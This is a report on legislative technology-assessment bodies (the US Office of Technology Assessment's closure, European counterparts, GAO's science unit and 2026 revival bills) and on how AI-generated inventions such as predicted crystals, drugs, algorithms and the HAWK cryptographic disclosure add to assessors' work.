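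The office's defenders could point out that the paper's preface explained how a background paper differed from a full assessment. Carter wrote that he had seen classified studies but did not need to publish their details, because the important features of the weapons depended on well-known physics. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, though Warner described them as unsympathetic to missile defence.

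The Office of Technology Assessment followed with a full assessment in 1985. The outside panel it appointed included a retired Air Force general and a vice president of the missile maker Martin Marietta. Keiper calls this report more balanced and thorough, but it still gave supporters of the programme little hope. In a third study, in 1988, the office warned that the shield would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time anyone needed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. Republican Senator Jesse Helms said the office had been obsessed with proving Reagan wrong.

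The critics had a stronger case on procedure than on substance. The office knew that the subject was highly controversial and should have given the first paper the usual panel and review. But two longer studies reached similar conclusions, so the missing panel probably did not determine the result. Those studies were not fully independent of the first paper, because the same division of the office supervised them. Later events did not show who was right, because the United States never built the shield that Reagan had described and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

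The episode also shows that an early assessment can be both useful and easy to attack. Carter admitted that the proposed weapons were too vague for the detailed analysis that earlier missile systems had received, so he relied on general properties that were unlikely to change, such as how long a rocket burns. He could then reach definite conclusions years before anyone had a design, but supporters of the weapons could always reply that a better design would come.

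Keiper thinks the resentment lasted until 1995, although leading Republicans rarely gave bias as a reason in public. Some former staff told him that 80 to 90 per cent of their colleagues were Democrats. The timing also suggests that party mattered, because the office survived two decades of complaints and then closed within a year of the Republican victory.

However, distrust over missile defence did not always lead to support for closing the office. Warner wanted a thorough review of it but thought that a responsible office served legitimate needs. In 1984 Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to examine the office's operations, but in 1995 he was one of the sponsors of the Senate amendment to save its work.

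### Too few members who needed it

Hatch and other sponsors of that amendment had served on the office's board. Four of the six sponsors, two from each party, were board members in 1984. The group is small, but its makeup suggests that knowing the office well could matter more than party.

Most members of Congress did not know the office well. Its formal studies went to committee leaders, and Keiper writes that the many new members elected in 1994 were practically unaware that it existed. Warner reports, however, that in practice any member could ask for a briefing, a workshop or a background paper. Because the office mainly served senior members, it had few supporters after the election replaced so many of them. In 1995 the House did not formally appoint its members of the office's board.

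Erica Goldman, who wants Congress to rebuild the office, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (October 2026) that it closed mainly because too few members ever used it. In her view, it earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience.

The three terms come from David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who studied why decision makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. Advice is credible if its evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound. It is legitimate if the people with a stake in the decision believe the advisers were unbiased and treated their interests and values fairly. It is salient if it answers a question the decision maker faces, in time to be useful. Chemists could find a study of battery fires sound, and manufacturers and firefighters could consider it fair, but it would not be salient if it arrived a year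 after the vote on fire rules.

Cash and his colleagues also found that attempts to strengthen one of these qualities usually weaken the others. At the office, for example, sending a draft to as many as 100 outside reviewers made a report more credible but slower. Requiring agreement between the two parties' committee leaders made a study more legitimate but left most members with no part in ordering it.

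The office was very useful to a few members of Congress, though the rest hardly noticed it, so Goldman goes too far in saying that it never had salience. In 1983, for example, a committee asked it to assess lie detectors. The office found no scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited their use by employers. Keiper thinks the report was an important reason for the limits. Other committees used the office's work on Medicare and the Clean Air Act. Its legitimacy, however, was less secure than Goldman suggests, because many Republicans still considered it biased.

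The House vote of 220 to 204 is evidence against even this version, since a majority was willing to pay for the work, though some members may have been reacting to the previous day's disputed count. Voting for an amendment is also easier than fighting for it in negotiations with the Senate, and few of the members who negotiated wanted to do that.

The change of majority and the promise to cut Congress's own budget first seem to have put the office in danger, and its narrow support made it easy to abolish. Republican distrust of the office probably contributed, though it is harder to measure because Republicans seldom voiced it. The complaints that the office duplicated others' work and delivered reports late were convenient public arguments, but only the one about lateness had much evidence behind it.

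### Denmark and Flanders

Nobody accused the Danish Board of Technology of being a tool of one party, and organisers in many countries had copied its consensus conferences. A centre-left government took office in October 2011 and decided in November to end the Board's grant in the next budget. Technology assessment bodies elsewhere in Europe protested, but the government did not restore the money.

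In June 2012 the Board became a private foundation. Its staff kept working and led the World Wide Views meetings on biodiversity that September. But a foundation without a regular grant has to find a client or funder for each project, which makes it harder to study subjects that nobody wants to pay for. Even so, the Danish foundation did better than the private institute set up by former staff of the US office, which did not last long.

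Maja Horst, a Danish scholar of science communication, argued in *On the Weakness of Strong Ties* (2014) that the Board had relied on its close ties to the state and had not built active public support. When the government withdrew, the Board had no large group of citizens ready to campaign for it.

This is plausible, and the Board's method may have added to the problem. A consensus conference involved about 14 people intensely, but only while it lasted. Its reports reached the press and parliament, but newspaper readers do not become members or donors. The earlier survey found that even in parliament, few members credited the conferences with much effect.

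Horst's argument is hard to test, however, because few advisory bodies have a public following and most keep their grants. The argument also leaves open whether a popular campaign would have changed a budget that the government had already settled. Foreign colleagues could vouch for the quality of the Board's work, but they could not put electoral pressure on the Danish government.

The Flemish parliament founded its institute in Brussels by decree in 2000 and closed it at the end of 2012. The institute used both expert studies and citizen panels. Members of parliament held half the seats on its board, and parliament funded it directly. This gave it the close link to elected members that the Danish Board lacked, but the link was not enough to keep it open. The Flemish parliament's reasons for closing it are much less well documented than those of the US Congress, so the case is more useful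 for ruling out simple explanations than for supporting one.

### The offices that survived

Four European bodies that began work between 1986 and 1990 outlasted all three. The table compares them with the ones that closed or lost their funding. The budgets for the four European bodies are approximate and date from around 2012.

| Body | Legal basis | Yearly budget and who paid | Role of members and committees |
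|---|---|---|---|
| US office, closed 1995 | Act of Congress | $22 million, Congress | Twelve members on the board; committee leaders requested most studies |
| Danish Board, lost its grant in 2011 | Act of parliament | 13 million kroner around 2001, a ministry | Received reports; the Board chose its own subjects |
| Flemish institute, closed 2012 | Decree of parliament | Flemish parliament | Members held half the seats on the board |
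| German office | Parliament's rules of procedure | €2 million, parliament | The research committee decides which studies go ahead |
| British office | Decision of both Houses | Less than £1 million, Parliament | MPs and peers form most of the board |
| Dutch Rathenau Institute | Ministerial order | €5 million, a ministry | Receive reports; an independent board sets the programme |
| European Parliament's panel | Parliament's internal rules | Less than €1 million for studies, parliament | Members from several committees choose the studies |

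A strong legal basis did not protect these offices. All three bodies that closed or lost their grants were based on an act or decree, while the survivors depended on internal rules, resolutions or a minister's order. In the US, Congress closed the office by ending its funding but never repealed the 1972 Act, so the office still exists in law.

A small budget may help an office survive, because closing a cheap office gives politicians few savings to announce. The British office cost a small fraction of what Congress spent on its own office. But the Danish Board was abolished even though it was also cheap, and the Rathenau Institute, which has the largest budget of the four surviving offices, survived the same years of austerity.

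Control by members of parliament seems at first to be a better explanation for survival. In Germany, a committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, oversees the office, and each party group names a member to follow its work. The Bundestag hires a research institute in Karlsruhe to run the office under a five-year contract. Members can end the arrangement each time the contract expires, but so far they have always renewed it. Because all the parties help choose the subjects, the members of a new majority have already used the office before they take power.

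The British office began in 1989 on private donations, and Parliament made it permanent only in 2001. It therefore had to win over members, or in Cash's terms establish its salience, before it had secure funding. This gave it a strong reason to be useful to ordinary members, and it wrote briefings for all of them, not only for committee leaders.

But ownership by legislators cannot fully explain which offices survived either. The US and Flemish bodies both had legislators on their boards, and both closed. The Rathenau Institute resembled the Danish Board in several ways. A ministry paid for it, it chose much of its own work, and it tried to stimulate public debate as well as advise parliament. If Horst is right, it was just as exposed as the Danish Board, but it survived.

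Closeness to committees helped the German office, whose committee includes every party group, but hurt the office in Washington by tying it to senior members who lost much of their power in a single election. The effect may depend on how many people the link includes and whether it survives a change of majority, but this is a guess based on two cases.

Seven cases are too few to separate this many possible causes. Elections came shortly before the American and Danish decisions, but assessment survived changes of government in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands. The cases are also not independent, because the Europeans had studied the US office and could learn from its closure. Chance probably mattered as well, since one House vote in 1995 was decided by a single ballot.

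The evidence from within each case is more useful than the comparison between cases, because it includes who proposed closing the office, what they said and who objected. There is plenty of this evidence for the United States but little for Flanders. Adding cases in which a parliament considered closing its office and decided to keep it would help, especially if the records name the members who defended it.

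## Shorter reports and attempts to rebuild the US office, 2002 to 2026

When GAO took up technology assessment in 2002, it wrote long reports much like those of the closed Office of Technology Assessment. It later added two-page briefings. Supporters of the old office kept trying to reopen it. Their latest bill, from October 2026, would require the office to answer questions within two weeks.

### Technology assessment at GAO

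GAO began with a pilot study on biometrics, the recognition of people by their fingerprints, irises or other physical features. Congress wanted tighter border controls after the attacks of September 2001. GAO examined whether the equipment worked, what it would cost, and how it might affect privacy and travel.

The Congressional Research Service counts 16 GAO assessments between 2002 and 2019, or about one a year. In January 2019 GAO set up a science and technology unit with 49 people. The unit had 129 by July 2022, according to GAO (2022), and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025.

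The unit's output rose as its staff grew. It published 32 assessments between 2019 and early 2025, six of them in 2024. The old office started about 20 projects a year with roughly 200 people, but comparing the two understates the GAO unit's work, because the unit also audits federal science programmes and issued 23 audit reports in fiscal 2024.

GAO spends about $812 million a year and has roughly 3,500 employees. If the unit's staff cost as much as the average GAO employee, 175 of them would cost about $40 million a year. This rough estimate is close to the old office's last full budget in today's dollars.

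GAO often chooses the subjects of its assessments itself, so that one report can serve several committees. For example, four committees and eight individual members had expressed interest in its 2023 study of fusion energy. Audits mostly come from requests and legal mandates, which take priority over work that GAO starts itself. Heavy demand for audits could therefore delay the assessments meant to be the most forward-looking.

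GAO also tries to reach members whom the old office neglected. Senior officials act as "ambassadors" to members who do not lead a committee or subcommittee, and the chief scientist holds weekly office hours in a House building. By February 2025, GAO had responded to every congressional request on science and technology. This suggests that the unit could still keep up with demand, though it does not show how many members would ask for more if they expected a useful answer.

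One of the unit's audits shows how long it can take to produce new evidence. GAO bought 12 prenatal supplements and had a laboratory check whether they contained the nutrients on their labels. Eleven did not fully match their labels. The audit took almost nine months, even though it covered a narrow question about a few products already on sale and used established tests. GAO counts it among its faster projects.

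### Two-page and four-page reports

In 2019 Congress received a study it had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises governments on management. The academy examined six kinds of scientific support for Congress and found gaps in four: short and medium-length reports, informal advice, contact with outside experts, and horizon scanning (looking for developments that may matter later).

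GAO introduced its two-page Science & Tech Spotlights the same year. Each one explains how a technology works, how mature it is, what it might be good for and what policy questions it raises. GAO typically takes three months to produce one, and it had issued 53 by February 2025.

European parliaments also publish short reports. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is best known for its POSTnotes, traditionally four pages long. The writers, often doctoral students on three-month placements, review the research and interview people from universities, industry, government and charities. The European Parliament's technology panel publishes two-page notes that begin with a "What if…?" question and describe a technology's possible effects and how lawmakers might prepare.

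| Format | Usual length | Time to produce | Review | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO technology assessment | Often 50 to 100 pages | Often a year or more | Outside experts advise and comment on drafts | A recommended choice among the options |
| GAO Spotlight | 2 pages | About 3 months | GAO's internal checks | Developed policy options |
| British POSTnote | 4 pages | About 3 to 4 months | Outside experts comment on the draft | Recommendations and new research |
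| European Parliament "What if…?" note | 2 pages | No standard time known | In-house; the authors are responsible for the content | Most of the evidence and any detailed comparison of options |

The longer format lets GAO include expert advice and policy options. GAO drew on 280 outside experts for 19 assessments, or about 15 per assessment. Its 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine, which tries to restore or replace damaged tissue, set out 11 policy options, with points to consider for each. One option was to give smaller companies better access to regulatory experts.

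A Spotlight on generative AI in health care, from September 2024, is much less specific about what Congress could do. It says these systems can design new drug candidates, and reports that about 70 drugs developed with some help from generative AI were in clinical trials by December 2023, with none yet on the market. It also raises the question of how to balance the benefits against protections for patients and their data. A member of Congress could learn the basics from it in ten minutes, but would need further help to write a law.

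That may be a reasonable trade. The old office's reviewers found in 1993 that almost half of its full reports barely analysed the options they presented, so length did not guarantee useful advice. GAO has also tried a middle course, publishing shorter assessments on subjects such as wearable devices and weather modification.

Three months can still be too slow for a committee that is about to vote, so GAO's staff give informal advice, sometimes within 24 hours. They gave more than 90 consultations on science and technology in 2024, and over two years they commented on 17 draft bills. They advised one committee's staff continuously for six months before the committee debated several AI bills. Informal advice probably reaches a committee closer to its decision than any report does. But it does not go through the outside review that a full assessment receives, and other experts seldom get a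 chance to correct it.

GAO says it has substantially closed the gaps that the 2019 study identified. Its evidence mostly measures activity, such as the number of reports, meetings and consultations. Nobody appears to have tested independently whether members now make better use of technical advice. Takano (2024), a Democratic congressman from California, asked a House subcommittee to order a follow-up study if it would not pay to reopen the old office.

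### Reopening the office under the 1972 law

The 1972 Act is still in force, so Congress could reopen the Office of Technology Assessment by funding it. Congressional leaders would also have to appoint a new board of senators and representatives, and the board would have to choose a new advisory council.

House Democrats tried this route in 2019, when they proposed $6 million for the office in the bill that funds Congress (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). The House passed the bill with the money in it, but the final law provided none.

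Even if the attempt had succeeded, the office would have been small. At GAO's average cost per employee, $6 million would have paid for about 26 people. At the old office's pace of one new project a year for every ten staff, they could have started two or three assessments a year.

Reopening the office under the old rules would also restore its weaknesses, including the rule that gave committee leaders most of the control over requests. Takano and his allies have therefore also tried to amend the Act. Their 2019 bill had 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican, according to CSRL (2026), a group that campaigns for the office's return. The next version had 31 co-sponsors, and the 2023 version had only 11. A companion bill in the Senate had a Republican co-sponsor, Thom Tillis, according to U.S. Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Tillis, Takano Introduce Legislation to Modernize Technology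 Access and Knowledge*. None of these bills became law.

### The bill of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 Takano introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act with fellow Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill would revive the office as the Congressional Office of Technology.

*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) says the office would report on emerging trends of national importance and have to answer questions within two weeks. It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. It would also have to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work.

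The sponsors' previous bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), shows in more detail how they wanted to change the old office. Unlike the 2026 bill, it had no two-week deadline, and the two may differ in other ways.

| | Old office under the 1972 Act | Office proposed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask for an assessment | Committee chairs, the board or the director | Any member or committee, the board or the director |
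| Choice among requests | The board approved studies | The board reviews requests; the office decides, and may put the most important first |
| Balance between parties | Equal seats on the board | Equal seats, and as far as possible an equal number of assessments for each party |
| Quick advice | Informal, with no explicit rule in the Act | Briefings and help with bills, without review by the board |
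| Publication | The office could publish its findings | The office must publish the findings of completed analyses |

Most of these changes respond to complaints about the old office. Letting every member request assessments would give more of them a reason to defend the rebuilt office. Letting staff give quick advice without the board's review would help reduce delays, and the rule on party balance might make charges of bias less persuasive. But if one party asked for 30 assessments and the other for five, the office could keep the numbers equal only by turning down most of the first party's requests.

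The 2026 bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress. Will points out that the sponsors introduced it with about two months left on the calendar and that it specifies no funding. If Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

### A new office or stronger agencies

Supporters argue that no existing agency has the right remit. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* says that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes, while the Congressional Research Service has to provide quick information on every subject before Congress. The new office would work only on technology, with a fast process for urgent questions and enough staff for deeper studies.

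This describes GAO as a whole fairly well, but its science unit already offers both quick advice and long assessments. The proposed office would differ more clearly in who controls it. Members of both parties would sit on its board and help choose its subjects, which could give them more interest in the results.

The need for independent advice is easier to defend. Kate Kohn writes in *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that AI companies' lobbyists are offering draft bills to Congress. One bill would let the government block an AI model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Members need someone other than the companies to tell them what such a threshold would allow. Senator Bartlett made a similar complaint in 1963 about scientists who testified for their own programmes.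 But GAO's staff can also give such advice, so the argument supports more technical capacity in Congress without settling where to put it.

The main argument for relying on the existing agencies is that they already have the staff. Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists, who supports the bill, estimates that the old office took most of a decade to establish its credibility and legitimacy. A new office might take as long, and $6 million would not pay for a range of expertise close to GAO's.

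The 2019 study recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small office to advise Congress on science and technology. Congress has given both agencies more money for this work but has not created the advisory office. The study did not evaluate reviving the old office, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO's capacity, so it is weak evidence against doing so.

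The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology revived the idea of an advisory office in July 2026. Its *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) describes a nonpartisan hub that would direct members' questions to the right experts in existing agencies and do its own research only when a question fell outside the agencies' work. The commission published a draft bill and invited members to sponsor it. The plan would be cheap and avoid much duplication, but it would add little capacity for long studies.

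Relying on GAO also exposes its science unit to cuts in the whole agency's budget. CSRL's *OTA* reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 per cent cut to that budget in June 2025. The law Congress passed that November kept the budget roughly level, but a cut of that size would probably have hurt the science unit even if nobody had objected to its work. A separate office would not share GAO's budget, but the fate of the old one shows that separate offices are easy to abolish.

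On balance, GAO is the better place to add capacity quickly, since it can hire into a working unit. The stronger reason for a separate office is that a board of members of Congress might create demand for assessments that GAO's outreach has not created. That benefit is uncertain, because the old office had such a board and most members of Congress still hardly knew the office.

### Many inventions at once

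As far as is known, the 2026 bill offers no way to assess many inventions at once. Its two-week deadline would help a member who needs existing research explained, but staff could not test a new material in that time. If the bill also lets every member submit requests, as the 2023 version did, the queue could grow quickly. One request from each of Congress's 535 voting and six non-voting members would be about 27 times the number of projects the old office started in a year.

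The 2023 bill would have let the office take the most important requests first. This triage would have applied only to questions from members of Congress, so a dangerous invention that no member had heard of would never have been considered. GAO's horizon scanning could catch some of these inventions, though on a small scale. GAO says its first horizon-scanning report, from November 2024, explored gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics.

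These offices handle large numbers of inventions mainly by writing about whole fields. The Spotlight on generative AI in health care would have been only slightly longer if 700 drugs had been in trials instead of 70. Such a report can help Congress decide how to protect patients' data or whether FDA needs more reviewers. It cannot show which drugs damage the liver, so someone still has to examine each drug.

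## AI systems as a source of inventions, 2020 to 2026

The amount of work AI creates for assessors depends more on how many of its designs people can make and use than on how many it proposes. No public body appears to keep a register of AI-generated inventions. The available numbers come from company announcements, scientific papers and surveys, which count things too different to add together sensibly.

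Computers have helped with discovery since the 1970s. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, describes early programs such as BACON, which used rules written by people to search for simple numerical laws connecting two measurements. Many newer systems are still specialised. For example, Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. AI agents do more of the research process. They read the literature, propose hypotheses and plan experiments, and some direct robots that carry out the experiments.

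A prediction is not always an invention. For example, AlphaFold mostly predicts the shapes of proteins that already exist in nature, though a chemist may use one of those shapes to design a drug. The table gives an example of AI-generated designs from each of four fields.

| Field | Proposed | Made or tested | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals, 2023 | 2.2 million | Other laboratories had independently made 736 | No known commercial product |
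| Medicines, to 2023 | No reliable count | 75 in human trials | No approvals |
| Virus genomes, 2025 | About 300, after computer filtering | 16 worked | Laboratory research |
| Algorithms, 2025 | Attempts at more than 50 open mathematical problems | Better than the best known answer in about a fifth | Related programs run Google's data centres |

### Predicted crystals and real materials

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its model GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. The company identified about 380,000 as the most stable and therefore the most promising for laboratories to make. A crystal counted as stable if calculations indicated that it would not break down into a mixture of other known compounds. The calculations did not show how to make the crystal or whether it was toxic.

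Researchers elsewhere had already made 736 of the structures without using the list. This was good evidence that the model could identify real crystals, but not that it had led anyone to a new one.

Two materials chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which few manufacturers could use. They also objected to calling the entries materials, because nobody had shown that most of them had a use.

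Attempts to make AI-selected compounds led to similar disputes. Alongside the GNoME announcement, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought the software had often classified a known compound, in which different metals share the same positions at random, as a new one in which each metal has its own position.

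In 2025 chemists made an oxide of tantalum and chromium that MatterGen, a Microsoft model, had designed for a target stiffness. The measured stiffness was within 20 per cent of the target. A critic then pointed out that chemists had described the same compound in the early 1970s.

These disputes are about novelty, which matters less to a safety regulator than to a scientist because an old compound can still be dangerous in a new use. But the disputes also show how much work it takes to turn a listed crystal into a substance that anyone can review. At the pace the Berkeley team reported, one robotic laboratory would need more than 400 years to make the 380,000 most promising crystals. EPA would see one of them only when a company planned to manufacture it.

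### Medicines and biological designs

Medicines are better documented because companies usually register trials on patients. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted 75 molecules discovered with the help of AI that had entered human trials by 2023. Of the 24 that had finished Phase I, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded. Of the 10 that had finished Phase II, which tests for signs that a treatment works, four succeeded.

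The first rate was well above the industry's usual one, and the second was about average. AI may therefore be better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at working out which molecules will treat a disease. Ten drugs are too few to be sure, since one more success would have raised the second rate from 40 to 50 per cent.

Some systems look for new uses for existing drugs, which can reduce the safety testing needed. To find treatments for liver scarring, Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two drugs from his own reading, and Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent, picked three. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, but two of the agent's blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate. The result is impressive, but it involved only five drugs and no patients, and the account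 comes from the company that built the system.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a similar system, Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin proposed a possible drug for the dry form of macular degeneration, an eye disease that often blinds older people. The two systems did in hours what usually takes a research team weeks or months, most of which is spent reading papers, refining hypotheses and interpreting data, not running trials.

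The cost of testing also affects which designs are tested. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that scientists are unlikely to pay for experiments on AI-generated hypotheses unless they have good reason to expect a result. A molecule may remain untested because it looked unpromising, because nobody had the money to test it, or because nobody noticed it.

Laboratories can test some biological designs much faster than companies can test drugs. In September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built about 300 designs, of which 16 produced working viruses. A success rate of about 5 per cent is acceptable when a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once, but a drug company could not afford it if each design needed a clinical trial.

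In biology, too, publishing an invention can come close to deploying it. In 2024 the company Profluent released the sequence of a gene editor designed by its AI and made it free for others to use. A laboratory with the right skills could order the DNA and start work without waiting for a factory or a product launch.

### Algorithms

Algorithms have gone from proposal to use faster than other AI-generated inventions. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve generates many candidate programs, keeps the ones that score highest and builds new ones from them. The company reports that AlphaEvolve has helped design the next generation of Google's AI chips and improved the analysis of genetic data.

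One of its programs assigns work to the computers in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. It had been running for more than a year when Google announced it in May 2025. The program was probably harmless, but people outside the company could not have assessed it in advance because they did not know it existed.

AlphaEvolve needs a way to score each candidate automatically, so it works best where a computer can measure success. It also improves only what the score measures, so if engineers reward a scheduling program for saving computer time, the search does not select against a side effect they left out of the score. For materials, someone still has to make and test the highest-scoring candidates, such as a promising catalyst, to find out whether they work.

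### The HAWK disclosure

An attack on a cryptographic scheme is also an algorithm, and it takes effect when others learn of it. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures. These signatures let a browser check, for example, that it has reached a bank's real website. HAWK was a candidate in a contest run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find signatures that future quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review.

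Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives the company's account. The model worked for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, consulted academics to confirm the result, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the research and posted the finding to NIST's public mailing list.

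A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the posting. The security company Qtonic Quantum (2026) cautions that the designers had known about the attack for weeks, so the 17 hours do not show how long they took to evaluate it. NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn.

Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of the designers of the method, HAWK. He said that people could still use HAWK securely, but that it would then be too inefficient to compete. Three or four earlier attacks had come very close to succeeding. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week.

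The disclosure did little harm because nobody had yet deployed HAWK, and the contest existed to find such weaknesses. People had broken earlier candidates too, one of them in an hour on a laptop. If HAWK had been protecting bank payments, publishing the attack might have helped criminals before the banks could replace HAWK. Keeping the attack secret would also have been risky, since another researcher could have found the same weakness and told nobody.

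Anthropic decided whom to tell, in what order and how long to wait before publishing, and no regulator had to approve the publication. The company asked what researchers should do if a model finds a weakness in a system that people already use, and said that academia, government and industry would have to work out the answer together.

Anthropic faced a milder version of that question four months later. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards that the US government had already chosen. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the government on 16 November and published two weeks later. The attack posed no practical danger, since breaking the encryption in use would take at least 10^301 operations.

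The process was less orderly than the one for HAWK. Over the weekend before publication, rumours spread that AI companies had found a way to break the internet's security, and 21 cryptographers from universities and industry announced a group to review such discoveries. The group offers companies and the public independent judgement, but it has no evident power to delay a publication.

Even in this field, checking a result can take much longer than producing it. People could confirm that the HAWK attack worked by running it. Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but nobody could run that attack in practice. The model found the improvement in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

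### Why patents are a poor measure

Patent offices keep the largest public records of inventions, but the records do not show which ones came from AI. Most published counts cover patents about AI. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted about 54,000 inventions related to generative AI in patent filings from 2014 to 2023. That total would include a better way to train a chatbot even if an engineer thought of it unaided, but it would usually leave out a battery compound that an AI system designed, because the patent would be about chemistry.

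The law also discourages applicants from crediting AI. The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light and named his AI system as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled against him in 2022 because only a human can be an inventor under American law. In November 2025 the US patent office told its examiners to treat AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and to ask whether a person had conceived the invention. Applicants therefore have reason to stress the human contribution, and they usually don't have to say whether AI helped.

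Many AI-generated inventions never reach a patent office. A company may keep an algorithm secret, and a researcher may publish one, as Anthropic did with the attack on HAWK. When someone applies for a patent, the patent office usually keeps the application confidential for 18 months, and the invention may already be in use by then.

A patent also doesn't show that an invention is safe. Examiners check whether it is new, useful, not obvious and described well enough for others to reproduce. The battery compound could meet all those requirements and still be toxic to the workers who make it.

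The backlog of patent applications is no better a measure of invention. At the start of 2025, the US patent office had more than 800,000 applications waiting for a first examination. That number depends on how many examiners the office has and how fast they work, as well as on how much people invent, so it can grow even when people aren't inventing more.

### The backlog of untested ideas

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about whether AI gives them more ideas than they can test. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. On average the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

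The answers to other questions fit the idea that testing has become the constraint. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter of all respondents, and closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering, said they were held up by experiments or data collection. Nearly half of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

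The researchers recruited the 637 people through online panels, which may attract heavy users of AI. That could bias the result by an unknown amount, and a larger sample from the same panels would not correct it. If the people had been chosen at random, the 41 per cent would rarely be off by more than four points by chance, so the gap between growing and shrinking backlogs would be real.

The survey also cannot show how large the backlogs are, because a researcher with two extra ideas would give the same answer as one with two thousand. It cannot prove that AI caused the growth, since a laboratory that loses a technician or a grant will also fall behind. A hypothesis about which gene causes a disease is also not an invention, though it may lead to one.

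The value of the untested ideas is uncertain too. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, said it did not examine their quality, though he suspects that many are worth considering (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Nearly half the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, so some of the backlog may be small variations on familiar work. *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (Lovén, 2026) offers the less hopeful explanation that the effort needed to produce plausible work that nobody can reproduce is falling faster than the effort needed to check it.

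Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, so their findings don't depend on scientists remembering how they used it. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists often asked the AI what to investigate when exploring new directions, but they usually supplied the idea themselves when working on a specific question. The essential design may therefore still come from a person in many projects that use AI.

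Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions, but these sessions end before the laboratory work begins. A better measure of AI invention would follow a random sample of AI proposals for several years and count how many were made, tested and used.

### A century of progress in a decade

The backlog would become far larger if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they base this forecast on how fast the supply of research labour could grow.

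Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. According to a March 2025 estimate, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run such models was growing about two and a half times a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI systems doing research to grow about 25-fold a year.

This makes little difference while AI does a small part of the research. But if AI one day contributes as much as all human researchers, the total amount of research would grow 13-fold in a year. If each group did 100 units of work in the first year, humans would do about 104 units the next year and AI systems 2,500. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the growth would be even larger, because the models would also become more capable.

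The argument assumes that AI will become able to replace human researchers across most of their work, and that computing power and efficiency will keep growing after it does. The paper estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs could grow roughly another 10,000-fold before it reaches limits such as electricity supply. The argument also assumes that the extra thinking will lead to new technology at something like the old rate, even when many researchers pursue the same ideas or wait for the same equipment.

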